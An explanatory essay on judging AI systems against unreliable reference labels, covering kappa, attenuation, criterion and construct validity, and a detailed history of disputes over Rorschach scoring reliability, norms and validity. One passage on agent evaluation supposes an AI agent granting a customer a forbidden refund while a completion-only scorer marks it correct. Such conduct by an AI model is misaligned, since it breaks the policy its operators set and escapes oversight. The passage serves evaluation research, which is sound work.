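# Evaluating AI Judgment When the Reference Answers Lack Validity

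## What it means for a reference answer to be unreliable or invalid

To test an AI system's judgment, developers usually collect cases, attach to each an answer they treat as correct, and count how often the system gives the same answer. These reference answers may come from doctors, paid raters, a panel of experts or an exam key. The score measures agreement with them, so its value as a measure of the system's judgment depends on their quality. Psychologists faced this problem decades before there were AI systems to test, and they supplied most of the vocabulary for it.

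Suppose clinicians use a personality test to sort patients into "disturbed" and "not disturbed", and an AI system reading the same test records agrees with them on 90% of the patients. Suppose also that nobody has shown that the clinicians' judgments predict anything, such as a later breakdown, a response to treatment or a diagnosis made by other means. The 90% agreement shows that the system can reproduce these clinicians' judgments, which may be enough for a clinic that only wants to save their time. But it isn't evidence that the system can recognise a disturbed patient, because there is no evidence yet that the clinicians can.

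The clinicians' verdicts are reference labels, the answers against which an evaluator scores a judgment, whether or not those answers are true. A criterion is the outside fact or measure that a test score or judgment should predict, such as admission to hospital within the year. People easily confuse the two because the label records the criterion in a good evaluation, but nobody in the clinic has recorded a criterion.

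### Reliability and chance agreement

Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements or different scorers give the same result. Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb (2000), in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, describe three kinds. Interrater reliability is high when two clinicians who read the same record reach the same verdict. Test-retest reliability is high when a patient gets a similar score a month later. Internal consistency is high when scores on test items meant to measure the same thing rise and fall together. A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, two clerks will calculate the same total from a mood questionnaire even if the patient's answers change from day to day.

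Percentage agreement is a poor measure of interrater reliability, because two raters who both say "yes" most of the time will often coincide by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 85% of items and each says "yes" to 80% of them. If their answers were independent, both would say "yes" on 64% of the items (0.8 × 0.8) and both would say "no" on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

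The correction can give very different scores to observers with the same raw agreement. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York teaching page, gives an artificial example in which observer A answers "no" for 80 people out of 100. Observer B also answers "no" for 80 people, while observer C answers "no" for everybody. Both agree with A on 80 people, but kappa is 0.37 for B and zero for C. The AI system in the clinic could be behaving like observer C. If the clinicians call nine patients in ten "not disturbed", a program that prints "not disturbed" every time will agree with them 90% of the time.

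Kappa is hard to interpret because it depends on how common each answer is. The York page works through the case of two raters who are each right with the same probability, whatever the true answer. If that probability is 90% and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of items. Kappa is 0.64 if half the items are truly "yes", but about 0.25 if only 5% are, even though the raters' skill and rate of agreement are the same. A kappa from one population therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, and the labels that textbooks attach to it ("moderate", "good") are a rough guide at best.

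Percentage agreement and kappa measure whether raters agree, not whether they are correct. Two clinicians who were taught the same mistaken rule can reach a kappa of 1.

### Criterion validity and construct validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. It belongs to the interpretation, so the same test can be highly valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Lilienfeld and colleagues give the example of human figure drawings, which may be a moderately valid sign of artistic ability but a largely invalid sign of mental disorder.

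The simplest kind of validity to check is criterion validity, which is how well a score predicts or matches a chosen criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe giving people the test, obtaining an independent criterion measure for the same people, and computing the correlation. The study tests predictive validity if the criterion is measured later, and concurrent validity if it is measured at about the same time. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats predictive validity as whether an evaluation score forecasts performance in real deployment.

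A good result on this check can still mislead. Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that researchers often begin with two known groups of about equal size, while practitioners are usually looking for something rare. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of disturbed patients and 20% of the others. In a study with equal groups, four out of five patients who show the sign are disturbed. In a clinic where 50 patients in 1,000 are disturbed, 40 of them show the sign, but so do 190 of the other 950, so only about 17% of the patients who show it are disturbed. A measure can also lack incremental validity, meaning that it adds nothing to the information already available. A test that takes hours to give and score may predict a criterion well and still add nothing to a short questionnaire.

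Often, though, there is no good criterion to predict. No record shows how anxious a person really is in the way that hospital records show whether someone was admitted. Construct validity is how well a score tracks a property that no single criterion defines, and researchers have to judge it from a network of evidence. The idea came out of a committee of the American Psychological Association, where Meehl and a colleague were working out how standards for tests should apply to projective techniques. In these tests, such as the Rorschach inkblots, the tester infers personality or disorder from how a person interprets ambiguous material. Cronbach and Meehl held that researchers must investigate construct validity when neither an outside criterion nor an agreed range of items to sample, such as the words in a spelling syllabus, fully defines the quality they want to measure.

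Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychologist who wants to know whether counting the dots in a test figure is a sign of "compulsive rigidity", and who uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient does not count the dots, yet the psychiatrist rates him as rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the man was rather easy-going but leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and this decided the rating. On the face of it, Cronbach and Meehl observe, counting dots may be as good or as poor a sample of rigidity as straightening blotters. Using the psychiatrist's rating as the criterion does not make it more accurate. Similarly, an expert's verdict can still be wrong after a developer enters it in an answer key.

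An investigator can instead check a measure against several predictions from theory. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That figure needs no interpretation as a statement about sweating, but if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, it might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. Ambition now looks like a poor explanation, and anxiety a fairly good one. Dell and Rambachan (2026) restate this logic in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review of AI-generated data in economics. Theory predicts what the measure should correlate with and what it should stay distinct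 from. Each prediction that holds narrows the field of plausible measures, though no single one is conclusive. They acknowledge that if the theory is weak, a prediction may fail because the theory is wrong.

A measure can even become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to judge it. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the thermometer. The notion of temperature began with things that felt hot to the touch, and people first took an interest in mercury because it expanded when things felt hotter. They came to trust the thermometer over touch because observers agreed closely on its readings, the readings gave steadier melting points, and physics eventually explained these results. An AI system could in principle become more trustworthy than the experts who labelled its test cases in the same way. An evaluator with only the experts' labels would not find out, because every case in which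 the system was right and the experts were wrong would count as an error by the system.

Dell and Rambachan distinguish two ways a measurement can go wrong. The definition may fail to capture the concept, or the procedure may fail to carry out the definition. Evaluators of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) can run into the first problem while guarding against the second. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that researchers have treated different scoring methods as interchangeable measures of "success", differing only in accuracy. But whether an agent completed the task is a separate question from whether it followed its policy. If an agent gives a customer a forbidden refund, a scorer who checks only whether the request was completed will mark the agent correct, even if the scorer makes no mistakes.

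### How unreliability limits validity

Reliability and validity are linked by a formula that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904, as Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, recounts, he split an observed score into a true score and an error, and worked out how to correct correlations for the error. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them, an effect known as attenuation:

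observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

Here r is the correlation, and each reliability is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the quality that a test measures has a true correlation of 0.50 with the criterion, and the reliabilities are 0.80 for the test and 0.50 for the criterion. The observed correlation is then 0.50 × √(0.80 × 0.50), or about 0.32. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation explained, which appears to be 10% when the true figure is 25%.

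The formula also limits how high the observed correlation can be. Even if the true correlation is 1 and the test is perfectly reliable, the observed correlation with a criterion whose reliability is 0.50 cannot be expected to exceed √0.50, or about 0.71. A flawless AI system would look mediocre against such labels, and no improvement to the system would help. The same limit applies when the test is unreliable, which is why Lilienfeld and colleagues hold that validity cannot be high when reliability is very low.

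High reliability does not make a measure valid. If the true correlation is zero, the observed correlation is zero too, however reliable both measures are. For example, a shop assistant can measure shoe size very reliably, but the result is useless as a measure of honesty.

Researchers can use the formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* lists some cautions. The correction can help show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two things are unrelated, but it does not improve the measures or their power to predict, and it is no substitute for measuring precisely. It also assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to each other. If the AI system in the clinic learned from the same clinicians who now supply its reference labels, it may share their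 mistakes, and the observed correlation can be higher than the true one.

### Random error, systematic error and indeterminate items

Labels can therefore be bad in more than one way, and the remedies differ. One problem is random error. Collins, who writes about decision-making, gives the example of a bathroom scale that shows a different reading each time you step on it. In labels, random error means mistakes unrelated to the item's features or to the judgment under evaluation, as when a rater's finger slips or a tired doctor misreads a line. The remedy is to collect several labels for each item, just as averaging ten readings from the scale gets you closer to the right weight.

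If a scale always reads four kilograms too heavy, averaging more readings will not remove the error. Systematic label error likewise consists of mistakes that follow a pattern, which a model can learn or exploit. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites the use of health spending to stand in for health need, even though some people have less access to care and so cost less. It also cites labels for toxic language that vary with the writer's dialect. An arrest record can be accurate about the arrest and still be a bad label for dangerousness, because it reflects where the police were looking as well as what people did. More labels from the same source do not correct these errors. A second source that shares the fault doesn't help either, since indicators may agree, as Mukundan and colleagues warn, because the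 same institutional bias affects all of them. The evaluator needs independent evidence about what the label means. Mukundan and colleagues' favourable example is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease with a clinical definition and signs visible in a photograph of the retina, which give a biological reason to expect an eye specialist's reading of the photograph to track the disease.

The last fault is indeterminacy, which means that more than one label is reasonable for an item. If a perfect scale shows that a suitcase weighs 15 kilograms, a baggage handler and a traveller with a bad back may still disagree about whether it is heavy, and neither is mistaken. Taking a majority vote hides the disagreement without resolving it. It is better to ask a narrower question, such as whether the suitcase is over the airline's limit, to keep the whole spread of answers as the label, or to leave the item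 out of the score.

Telling an indeterminate item from an ordinary error takes some knowledge of the subject. Olivier Sibony, in a joint interview with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in McKinsey Quarterly, said that when two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, "at least one of them must be wrong." But he defined noise as *unwanted* variability, because in some judgments people have good reason to differ. Errors and indeterminate items can also appear in the same set of labels. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the ground truth because nothing firmer was available. Some of the researchers' disagreements arose because one of them had misread a proposal, which a conversation can fix. Others were about how well a technique would work. That question presumably has a right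 answer, but until somebody tries the technique, more than one answer is reasonable. Baig and colleagues had the researchers talk in pairs, then kept the preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence. This is a sensible way to get more reliable labels, but it does not show that the preferred proposals are better research, and it leaves out the cases that divide the experts.

### Tasks that people cannot reliably judge

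Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two earlier definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) emphasized making good use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) emphasized supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

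*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, but people may still judge it well. Few people could specify exactly what makes a photograph a photograph of a bus, yet they can see whether there is a bus in it. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgment on it is systematically flawed. Deciding what a large body of experiments implies about the safety of a new AI system is an example, and the paper argues that research on aligning AI is full of such tasks. Hiring more people to label them helps little, because the additional people tend to make the same mistakes.

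## The Rorschach test: scoring agreement and norms

Psychologists have argued about the Rorschach inkblot test for most of its history. They found it hard to establish whether two people scoring the same record get the same numbers, and what numbers healthy people get. They needed to know both before they could settle whether the scores predict anything.

### From inkblots to scores

Hermann Rorschach, a Swiss psychiatrist, published his ten symmetrical inkblots in 1921. Five are in black and white and five include colour. The examiner hands over the cards one at a time, asks "What might this be?" and writes down the answers word for word. The respondent may give any answer, and more than one per card. Afterwards the examiner asks questions about the answers to help decide how to code them. According to Lilienfeld and colleagues, going through the cards takes about 45 minutes, and scoring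 and interpretation take another hour and a half to two hours.

The scorer gives each answer several codes. Location records whether the person used the whole blot or one part of it. Determinants are the qualities that shaped the answer, such as outline, colour, shading or imagined movement. Content is what the person saw, such as an animal, a human figure or food. Further codes record how well the object fits the blot and whether the person reasoned or spoke oddly. The scorer then adds up the codes across all the answers and combines them into ratios and indexes. The Egocentricity Index, for example, is three times the number of reflections ("trees reflected in a lake") plus the number of pairs ("two bears"), divided by the number of answers. Someone who gives 20 answers, including one reflection and six pairs, scores (3 + 6) / 20, or 0.45.

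A score of 0.45 means little on its own, so the last step is to compare it with norms, which are the scores of a sample of people with no known disorder.

Reading personality into such numbers rests on the projective hypothesis, which holds that people reveal aspects of their personality when they interpret something ambiguous, so an interpreter can infer those aspects from their answers. Lilienfeld and colleagues distinguish this from Freud's idea that people unconsciously attribute their own bad traits to others, which has done poorly in laboratory studies. The test requires only the milder claim that personality, needs and experience influence how people interpret things. Few psychologists dispute that claim, but it doesn't establish which code goes with which trait.

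### What the Comprehensive System was meant to repair

Wood, Nezworski and Stejskal recount in *The Comprehensive System for the Rorschach* what critics were saying about the test by the end of the 1960s. It had no standard rules for administration or scoring, scorers agreed poorly, the norms were inadequate, and evidence of validity was weak or missing. Results also shifted with circumstances, including the examiner's manner. American psychologists were using five competing systems at the time.

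John Exner, an American psychologist, published his Comprehensive System in 1974 to replace all five earlier systems. It set detailed rules for giving and scoring the test, and Exner supplied norms for adults and children and tables of scorer agreement. He also cited hundreds of studies by his own organisation, Rorschach Workshops, most of them unpublished. The system became the most widely used way to score the test, and a board of the American Psychological Association later praised Exner for the test's "resurrection". Textbooks repeated his assurance that every category in the system had a reliability of at least 0.85.

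Much of that assurance rested on percentage agreement, which doesn't correct for chance. In 1996 Wood and colleagues illustrated the problem with the code for inanimate movement, as in "a swaying tree", which appears in about 5% of answers. Two scorers who assign it at random to 5% of answers will agree about 90% of the time, nearly always because neither has used it. Exner's handbook reported agreement of 93% in one study and 95% in another. If the scorers used the code at the usual rate, these figures correspond to kappas (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.26 and 0.47.

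The criticism applies less to some of Exner's other figures. Viglione and Meyer point out in *An Overview of Rorschach Psychometrics for Forensic Practice* that scorers who have to match on every determinant in an answer would do so by chance only about 20% of the time. Agreement of 80% or more is therefore good evidence of reliability.

### Do scorers agree?

Acklin and colleagues (2000) ran one of the more careful tests of Exner's claim. Two graduate students, each with advanced training and at least three years' experience of the system, independently scored 20 records from patients and 20 from non-patients. The researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, which measures agreement on numerical scores as kappa does for categories, for about 95 scores. The correlations ranged from about 0.20 to 1.0, with a median in the low 0.80s, and roughly half were below 0.85. The Schizophrenia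 Index, which combines signs of distorted perception and disordered thinking, had a correlation of only 0.45 in one sample and 0.56 in the other.

Acklin and colleagues considered scoring reliabilities above 0.60 acceptable. Lilienfeld and colleagues accept that standard for research that compares groups, but doubt that psychologists should use scores with reliabilities below 0.80 to assess individuals. They note that no subtest of the Wechsler adult intelligence scale, a standard IQ test, has a scoring reliability below 0.90. The stricter standard seems right for a court report or a diagnosis, because any error affects the person being assessed.

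Gregory Meyer, a leading defender of the test, had reached higher estimates in 1997. He pooled 16 published studies and found kappas from 0.72 to 0.96, but these were for "segments", or groups of codes such as all the determinants or all the contents. Meyer regarded segments as a strict standard because two scorers agree on one only if they give an answer exactly the same codes within it. His critics replied that agreement on a segment could look excellent while agreement on individual scores inside it was poor. Most answers don't involve the rare codes, so scorers can match on most answers and still disagree whenever a rare code comes up.

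Meyer, Hilsenroth and colleagues, including Exner, answered the objection in *An Examination of Interrater Reliability for Scoring the Rorschach Comprehensive System* (2002) by reporting agreement for each score separately. Their results for beginners support the critics, since student scorers had a kappa of 0.74 for the content segment but only 0.26 for one rarely used content code. Experienced scorers did far better. Across 219 patient records, each scored by two people, the median intraclass correlation was 0.93, and the correlation for the Schizophrenia Index was 0.87.

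Meyer and colleagues also argued that samples of 20 records can mislead. An intraclass correlation compares the differences between scorers with the differences between patients. If 20 patients happen to be alike on some score, the coefficient drops even when the scorers rarely slip. To see how much this matters, the researchers drew 100 random sets of 20 records from their 219 and recalculated everything. For rare codes the small sets often gave figures that were much too low. For three of the scores on which Acklin's scorers did badly, however, bad luck in the draw is a poor explanation:

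| Score | Acklin and colleagues, two samples of 20 | Meyer and colleagues, 219 records | Lowest of 100 random sets of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia Index | 0.45 and 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Adjusted D (self-control under stress) | 0.53 and 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| X−% (distorted perception) | 0.62 and 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Five of the six values from Acklin's study are lower than any value in the 100 draws, probably because some pairs of trained scorers agree less than others. Non-patients may also differ less from one another than patients do, which would lower the coefficients in one of Acklin's samples, but this would not explain low values in the other sample, which consisted of patients.

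Meyer and colleagues then took another 57 records, replaced the codes for 30% of the answers with random wrong ones, and compared the altered records with the originals. The median reliability was still 0.82. Random errors partly cancel when a scorer adds up codes over a whole record, so they affect the totals less than the individual codes. A reliability in the low 0.80s, like the median in Acklin's study, is therefore compatible with wrong codes on three answers in ten.

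Systematic errors don't cancel in this way. One patient in the student sample gave eight sexual answers. For every one of them, one scorer coded the secondary content as part of a human body and the other coded it as anatomy. This record alone lowered the reliability of the anatomy score from 0.86 to 0.61.

### Agreement in ordinary practice

Researchers usually measure agreement between well-trained scorers who know that someone will check their work. Field reliability is the agreement that practitioners reach in everyday work, under time pressure. Wood and colleagues compare the difference to DNA testing, which is reliable in expert hands but less so in some commercial laboratories. In 1996 the best evidence they could find on the Rorschach's field reliability was a quiz that Exner had given to more than 300 people who had taken his workshops. The quiz-takers made errors on about 15% of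 determinants and about 27% of the special scores, which include the codes for disordered thinking. Exner called the results "disconcerting", but later editions of his handbook did not discuss them.

Two later studies are more encouraging. In a study by Meyer and colleagues, researchers at the Austen Riggs Center, a psychiatric hospital in Massachusetts, rescored 69 records that clinicians there had scored as part of their daily work. The median reliability was 0.95. *Field Reliability of Comprehensive System Scoring in an Adolescent Inpatient Sample* (McGrath, Pogge and colleagues, 2005) reports a similar comparison using the records of 84 adolescents in psychiatric care. For 87% of the codes on individual answers, reliability was above 0.60, and most values were above 0.80. Only one of the scores for whole records had inadequate reliability.

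Scorers who work in the same place may also share habits. Viglione and Meyer describe a preliminary study in which a third group of trained scorers recoded 80 records from two other research sites. The median reliability across sites was 0.72, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 in studies where the scorers had trained or worked together. They suggest that each site develops its own conventions for cases the manual leaves unclear. A high figure from one hospital therefore shows that its staff agree with each other, but a court also needs to know whether they would agree with an opposing expert who trained elsewhere.

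### The dispute over the norms

Suppose all scorers agree that a record contains one reflection. Exner's rules treated even a single reflection as a sign of a narcissistic streak, on the assumption that reflections are rare among healthy people. If reflections are common, the code the scorers agreed on doesn't distinguish this person from healthy people.

Shaffer, Erdberg and Haroian (1999) gave the Rorschach to 123 Californian adults who were not psychiatric patients. About one in six scored 4 or more on the Schizophrenia Index, which is in the pathological range, and 29% gave at least one reflection response. *Coming to Grips With Negative Evidence for the Comprehensive System* (Wood, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2001) reports that they also tended to look disturbed on the test's measures of perceptual accuracy, distorted thinking and emotional functioning. Yet their average IQ was about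 100, and their average scores on the MMPI-2, a standard personality questionnaire, were close to normal. Errors in Exner's norms seem a likelier explanation for these results than widespread psychological problems in the sample.

Faulty norms can also produce spurious findings in research. Wood and colleagues cite a 1994 book in which two psychologists compared prisoners who had antisocial personality disorder with Exner's norms and concluded that the prisoners showed narcissism, anxiety and pervasive thought disorder. But ordinary American adults show the same pattern when compared with those norms. A control group tested and scored in the same way would have exposed the problem.

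The critics next pooled 32 other samples of non-patients and found similar discrepancies. Viglione and Meyer objected that many of these samples did not represent the healthy population well. Twenty-two had no procedure for excluding patients or people who were functioning badly, and half consisted of students or the elderly. In one, the participants had to sit still with electrodes on their heads. Meyer preferred a set of 2,125 records from nine adult samples, most of them from outside the United States. The results resembled Exner's norms on 49 of 69 summary scores, which Meyer took as support for the norms. But the main remaining differences all made Exner's sample look healthier than the others, so Viglione and Meyer still advised psychologists to adjust their expectations.

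Exner's recruitment methods may explain part of the gap. He found most of his volunteers through workplaces, unions and social organisations, and donated to charity instead of paying them. This may have attracted well-adjusted people, or encouraged volunteers to take more care over their answers. The coding rules had also changed since he collected the sample. Critics asked for the unpublished studies behind the norms, but Exner's organisation could not release them in usable form, so outsiders could not check them.

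Exner began collecting a new sample in 1999. Among its first 450 members, 10% gave distorted perceptions in more than a fifth of their answers, up from 3% in the old norms. The share above the cut-off on the Depression Index rose from 5% to 14%.

The third-site recoding helps to explain why the samples differed. Half of its 80 records came from Exner's new sample and half from the Californian one. With the original coding, the two groups showed moderate or large differences on 36 of 129 scores. After coders who did not know where the records came from recoded them all, only three such differences remained. Because the answers had not changed, most of the apparent difference between the two groups of people came from differences in how their answers were scored. This was systematic label error, as described in the previous section, and a study of agreement within either site could not have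 detected it. The new figures mostly fell between the two originals, but those for how well the objects fitted the blots were closer to the Californian coding, which had made people look less healthy.

By 2018 the test's defenders had accepted the main criticism of its norms. Mihura and Meyer (2018) write in *Introduction to R-PAS* that Exner and his research council at first thought the criticism largely mistaken, but then found in their own research that the norms were substantially off for many important scores, including those that assess psychosis. Meyer and others had published international norms in 2007. The change affects how psychologists classify individuals. *Ideational Slippage in Middle-Aged and Older Adults* applied both standards to a score for disordered thinking in 16 people. Exner's cut-off of 10 flagged ten of them and the international cut-off of 19 flagged six, so four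 people were classified differently on the same answers.

Exner died in 2006, and about two years later his heirs decided not to develop the Comprehensive System further. Members of his research council and a forensic psychologist published a replacement in 2011, the Rorschach Performance Assessment System, or R-PAS. They drew on meta-analyses of validity to revise the scores and adopted the international norms with some modifications. About a fifth of the people in the R-PAS norms come from the United States and two-thirds from Europe. R-PAS puts results on the scale used for IQ tests, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so users no longer have to look up or memorise norms for more than 60 raw scores.

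### Why the number of answers matters

A person who gives 28 answers has twice as many chances to mention something violent or morbid as a person who gives 14. Interpreters take violent images as a sign of aggression and morbid ones as a sign of depression, so talkative people can look more disturbed just because they say more. An AI judge can similarly favour an answer for its length. In a 1993 study of psychiatric patients, Meyer found that the number of answers correlated 0.25 with the Suicide Constellation, an index of suicide risk, and 0.60 with the Hypervigilance Index. The number of answers therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in the first index and 36% in the second.

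The correlation alone doesn't prove that the indexes are biased, because disturbance itself could make people give more answers, which the test should pick up. But Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that the number of answers also rises with intelligence and differs between cultural and educational groups, so a healthy, well-educated person can score higher on an index of disturbance for reasons unrelated to mental health. Meyer also found that the Depression Index correlated with questionnaire measures of depression among patients who gave many answers, but not among those who gave an average number or few.

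A person's number of answers also varies from one test to the next. Viglione and Meyer report a French study in which volunteers took the test twice, three months apart, with a different examiner each time. The median correlation between the two occasions was 0.53 across 47 core scores. By the attenuation formula, a score with that reliability would be expected to correlate at most about 0.73 with even a perfect criterion. Viglione and Meyer note that some memory tests are no more stable, and that real changes in mood account for part of the variation. Scores were more stable among people who gave a similar number of answers both times.

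Exner's system only partly dealt with the problem. Some of its scores are percentages or ratios, which adjust for the number of answers, but many of the clinical indexes adjust only partly or not at all. Wayne Holtzman, an American psychologist, had already tried a more thorough solution in the 1960s. He made a new test with 45 inkblots and asked for exactly one answer to each, so everyone had the same number of chances to produce any given code. Clinicians largely ignored the test, though Lilienfeld and colleagues call its research base admirable. Meyer later proposed keeping the original ten cards and asking for exactly two answers to each, but this also drew little response.

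R-PAS takes a looser approach. If a person gives only one answer to a card, the examiner asks for another. After four answers, the examiner takes the card back and reminds the person how many to give. Mihura and Meyer, who helped develop the system, report that these rules reduced the variation in the number of answers and almost eliminated the need to repeat tests that produced too few answers. R-PAS still reports the number of answers as a score, because Mihura and Meyer think it reflects ability and motivation. It also counts how often the examiner had to ask for another answer or take a card back.

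## The Rorschach test: the dispute over what it should predict

Even with careful scoring and sound norms, a Rorschach score shows only how a person's answers differ from other people's. To interpret that difference, researchers must compare the score with something outside the test, and psychologists disagreed for decades about what that should be. The choice matters because the same scores appear nearly worthless when compared with people's descriptions of themselves, but fairly valid when compared with other people's assessments of them.

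### Three conditions for accepting a score

Lilienfeld and colleagues thought it unhelpful to ask whether the whole Rorschach is valid, since some of its scores may be valid and others not. They called a score "empirically supported" if several rigorous studies by independent research groups had found a consistent relation between it and a particular symptom, disorder, behaviour or personality trait.

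Independent replication guards against lucky results. Suppose researchers compare 65 worthless scores with a diagnosis, and count as a success any result that chance would produce at most one time in twenty. They can expect about three successes. If another laboratory retests those three, the chance that any of them succeeds again is about one in seven. The new laboratory is also less likely to repeat a fault in how the original group gave or scored the test.

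Focused reviews of the research supported only four Rorschach scores: an index of thought disorder, Exner's Schizophrenia Index, a scale for predicting how patients respond to treatment, and a scale of dependency. The Schizophrenia Index was the only one from Exner's Comprehensive System. In *Effective Use of Projective Techniques in Clinical Practice*, Garb, Wood and colleagues counted eight studies of Exner's revised Depression Index by researchers outside his organisation. Six found no significant relation between the index and psychiatric diagnoses, one had mixed results and one was clearly positive.

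There was also little sign that the Rorschach added to what psychologists already knew. In a 1985 experiment that Garb and colleagues describe, psychologists and advanced students had to distinguish between groups of patients, such as people with bipolar disorder and people with schizophrenia. They were right 76% of the time using the MMPI questionnaire, 58% using the Rorschach, and 74% using both. Statistical formulas sometimes combined the two tests better than psychologists did. Adding the Rorschach's Schizophrenia Index to MMPI scores improved predictions of who had schizophrenia, but adding its Depression Index raised the correlation with diagnoses of depression only from 0.33 to 0.35.

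Defenders of projective tests accused Lilienfeld and colleagues of errors and omissions, and argued that the corrected record was more favourable to the tests. Researchers had tried hundreds of combinations of score and criterion, so both sides' conclusions depended heavily on which results they counted.

### The Rorschach against the MMPI

A widely cited 1988 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies, had helped the Rorschach's reputation. Garb and two colleagues reanalysed its data ten years later in *The Validity of the Rorschach and the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory*. They criticised such meta-analyses for flaws such as including results calculated as correlations but leaving out those from other standard statistical tests. In studies that set out to confirm a predicted relation, they found that the MMPI explained 23% to 30% of the variation in the criterion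 and the Rorschach 8% to 13%, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.48 to 0.55 for the MMPI and 0.28 to 0.36 for the Rorschach.

In 1999, Hiller and colleagues drew a fresh sample of studies and found almost the same average correlation for the MMPI (about 0.30) and the Rorschach (about 0.29). But the MMPI did better when the criterion was a psychiatric diagnosis or another self-report measure, while the Rorschach did better when it was an outcome that researchers could record objectively. Supporters of either test could therefore claim theirs was better by choosing the criterion.

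Lilienfeld and colleagues accepted that an average near 0.30 meant some Rorschach scores had moderate validity. They suspected the true average was lower, because the meta-analyses covered only published studies and researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished. Their own meta-analysis of studies that used projective tests to detect child sexual abuse supported this, because the published studies reported much larger effects than the unpublished ones. An earlier meta-analysis had concluded that the tests could identify abused children, but according to Garb and colleagues, it had included only the positive results, even from articles that also reported negative ones.

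An average also gives a clinician little guidance. Irving Weiner, a leading proponent of the Rorschach, warned that averaging can hide more than it reveals when a test mixes highly valid scales with useless ones. A psychologist assessing a patient for depression needs to know how valid the Depression Index is, which an average across a hundred other scores doesn't show.

### Self-report or other people's assessments

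In *The validity of individual Rorschach variables* (2013), Mihura, Meyer and two colleagues reviewed the evidence score by score, which both sides needed. They searched the peer-reviewed literature for studies of the 65 main scores in Exner's system. They separated externally assessed criteria, such as diagnoses and observers' ratings, from introspectively assessed criteria, which were mainly self-report questionnaires. The average correlation was 0.27 with external criteria (770 results) and 0.08 with introspective criteria (386 results), so the scores explained about 7% of the variation in the former and less than 1% in the latter.

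The researchers graded each score only on its results against external criteria. Thirteen scores had excellent support, which required a correlation of at least 0.33, and 17 had good support, which required at least 0.21. Ten had modest support and 13 had little or none. For the remaining 12, the researchers found no study that tested what the score is supposed to measure. The best-supported scores mostly concerned perception and thinking. The Egocentricity Index, which counts pairs and reflections, was among the worst supported.

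Defenders of the test say that self-report was always the wrong criterion. In *Clarifying Sound and Suspect Use of the Rorschach in Forensic Mental Health*, de Ruiter, Giromini and colleagues (2023) prefer to describe the Rorschach as a task that shows how someone typically behaves when a problem has no clear solution, rather than as a projective test. A questionnaire records how people see themselves, or how they want others to see them. Someone whose reasoning is hard to follow may not know it, and a defendant in court may have good reason to hide a problem. If the two methods gather different information, their results shouldn't agree closely, and a Rorschach score that merely duplicated a questionnaire wouldn't justify the two hours the test takes.

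Critics reply that the defenders adopted this view after seeing the results. Hundreds of studies had compared Rorschach scores with questionnaires and diagnoses, and Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that the researchers expected to find correlations. Weiner wrote in 1997 that Exner's indexes could help identify schizophrenia and depression. Two years later he wrote that the Rorschach "is not a diagnostic test" and does not work very well as one. Other proponents held that agreement with questionnaires, interviews or observed behaviour was no more meaningful or desirable than disagreement, which would mean that no result could count against the test.

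The 2013 figures suggest that the defenders are right about part of the test. Even if self-report is the wrong criterion, a sound score should correlate with what other people observe, and 30 of the 65 scores did so at a good or excellent level. The average correlation was 0.26 for relations that the original studies had predicted and 0.29 for those they had not, so there was no sign that researchers had inflated the results by inventing predictions afterwards. But the argument about self-report is no defence of a score that also fails against external criteria. Some users of the test accepted the review's favourable verdicts and disputed its method only for the 13 scores with little or no support, arguing that it had misdescribed what those scores measure.

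Researchers can also check, without any outside criterion, whether scores that should reflect the same trait rise and fall together. Meyer predicted from Exner's interpretations that morbid answers, inanimate movement and several uses of shading would form a group reflecting distress. When he tested this in 1992, the scores did not group as predicted, and neither did the others he examined. He concluded that it was very doubtful that any theory would have predicted the pattern he found. Meyer compared Rorschach scores only with each other, so the choice between questionnaires and observers cannot explain this result.

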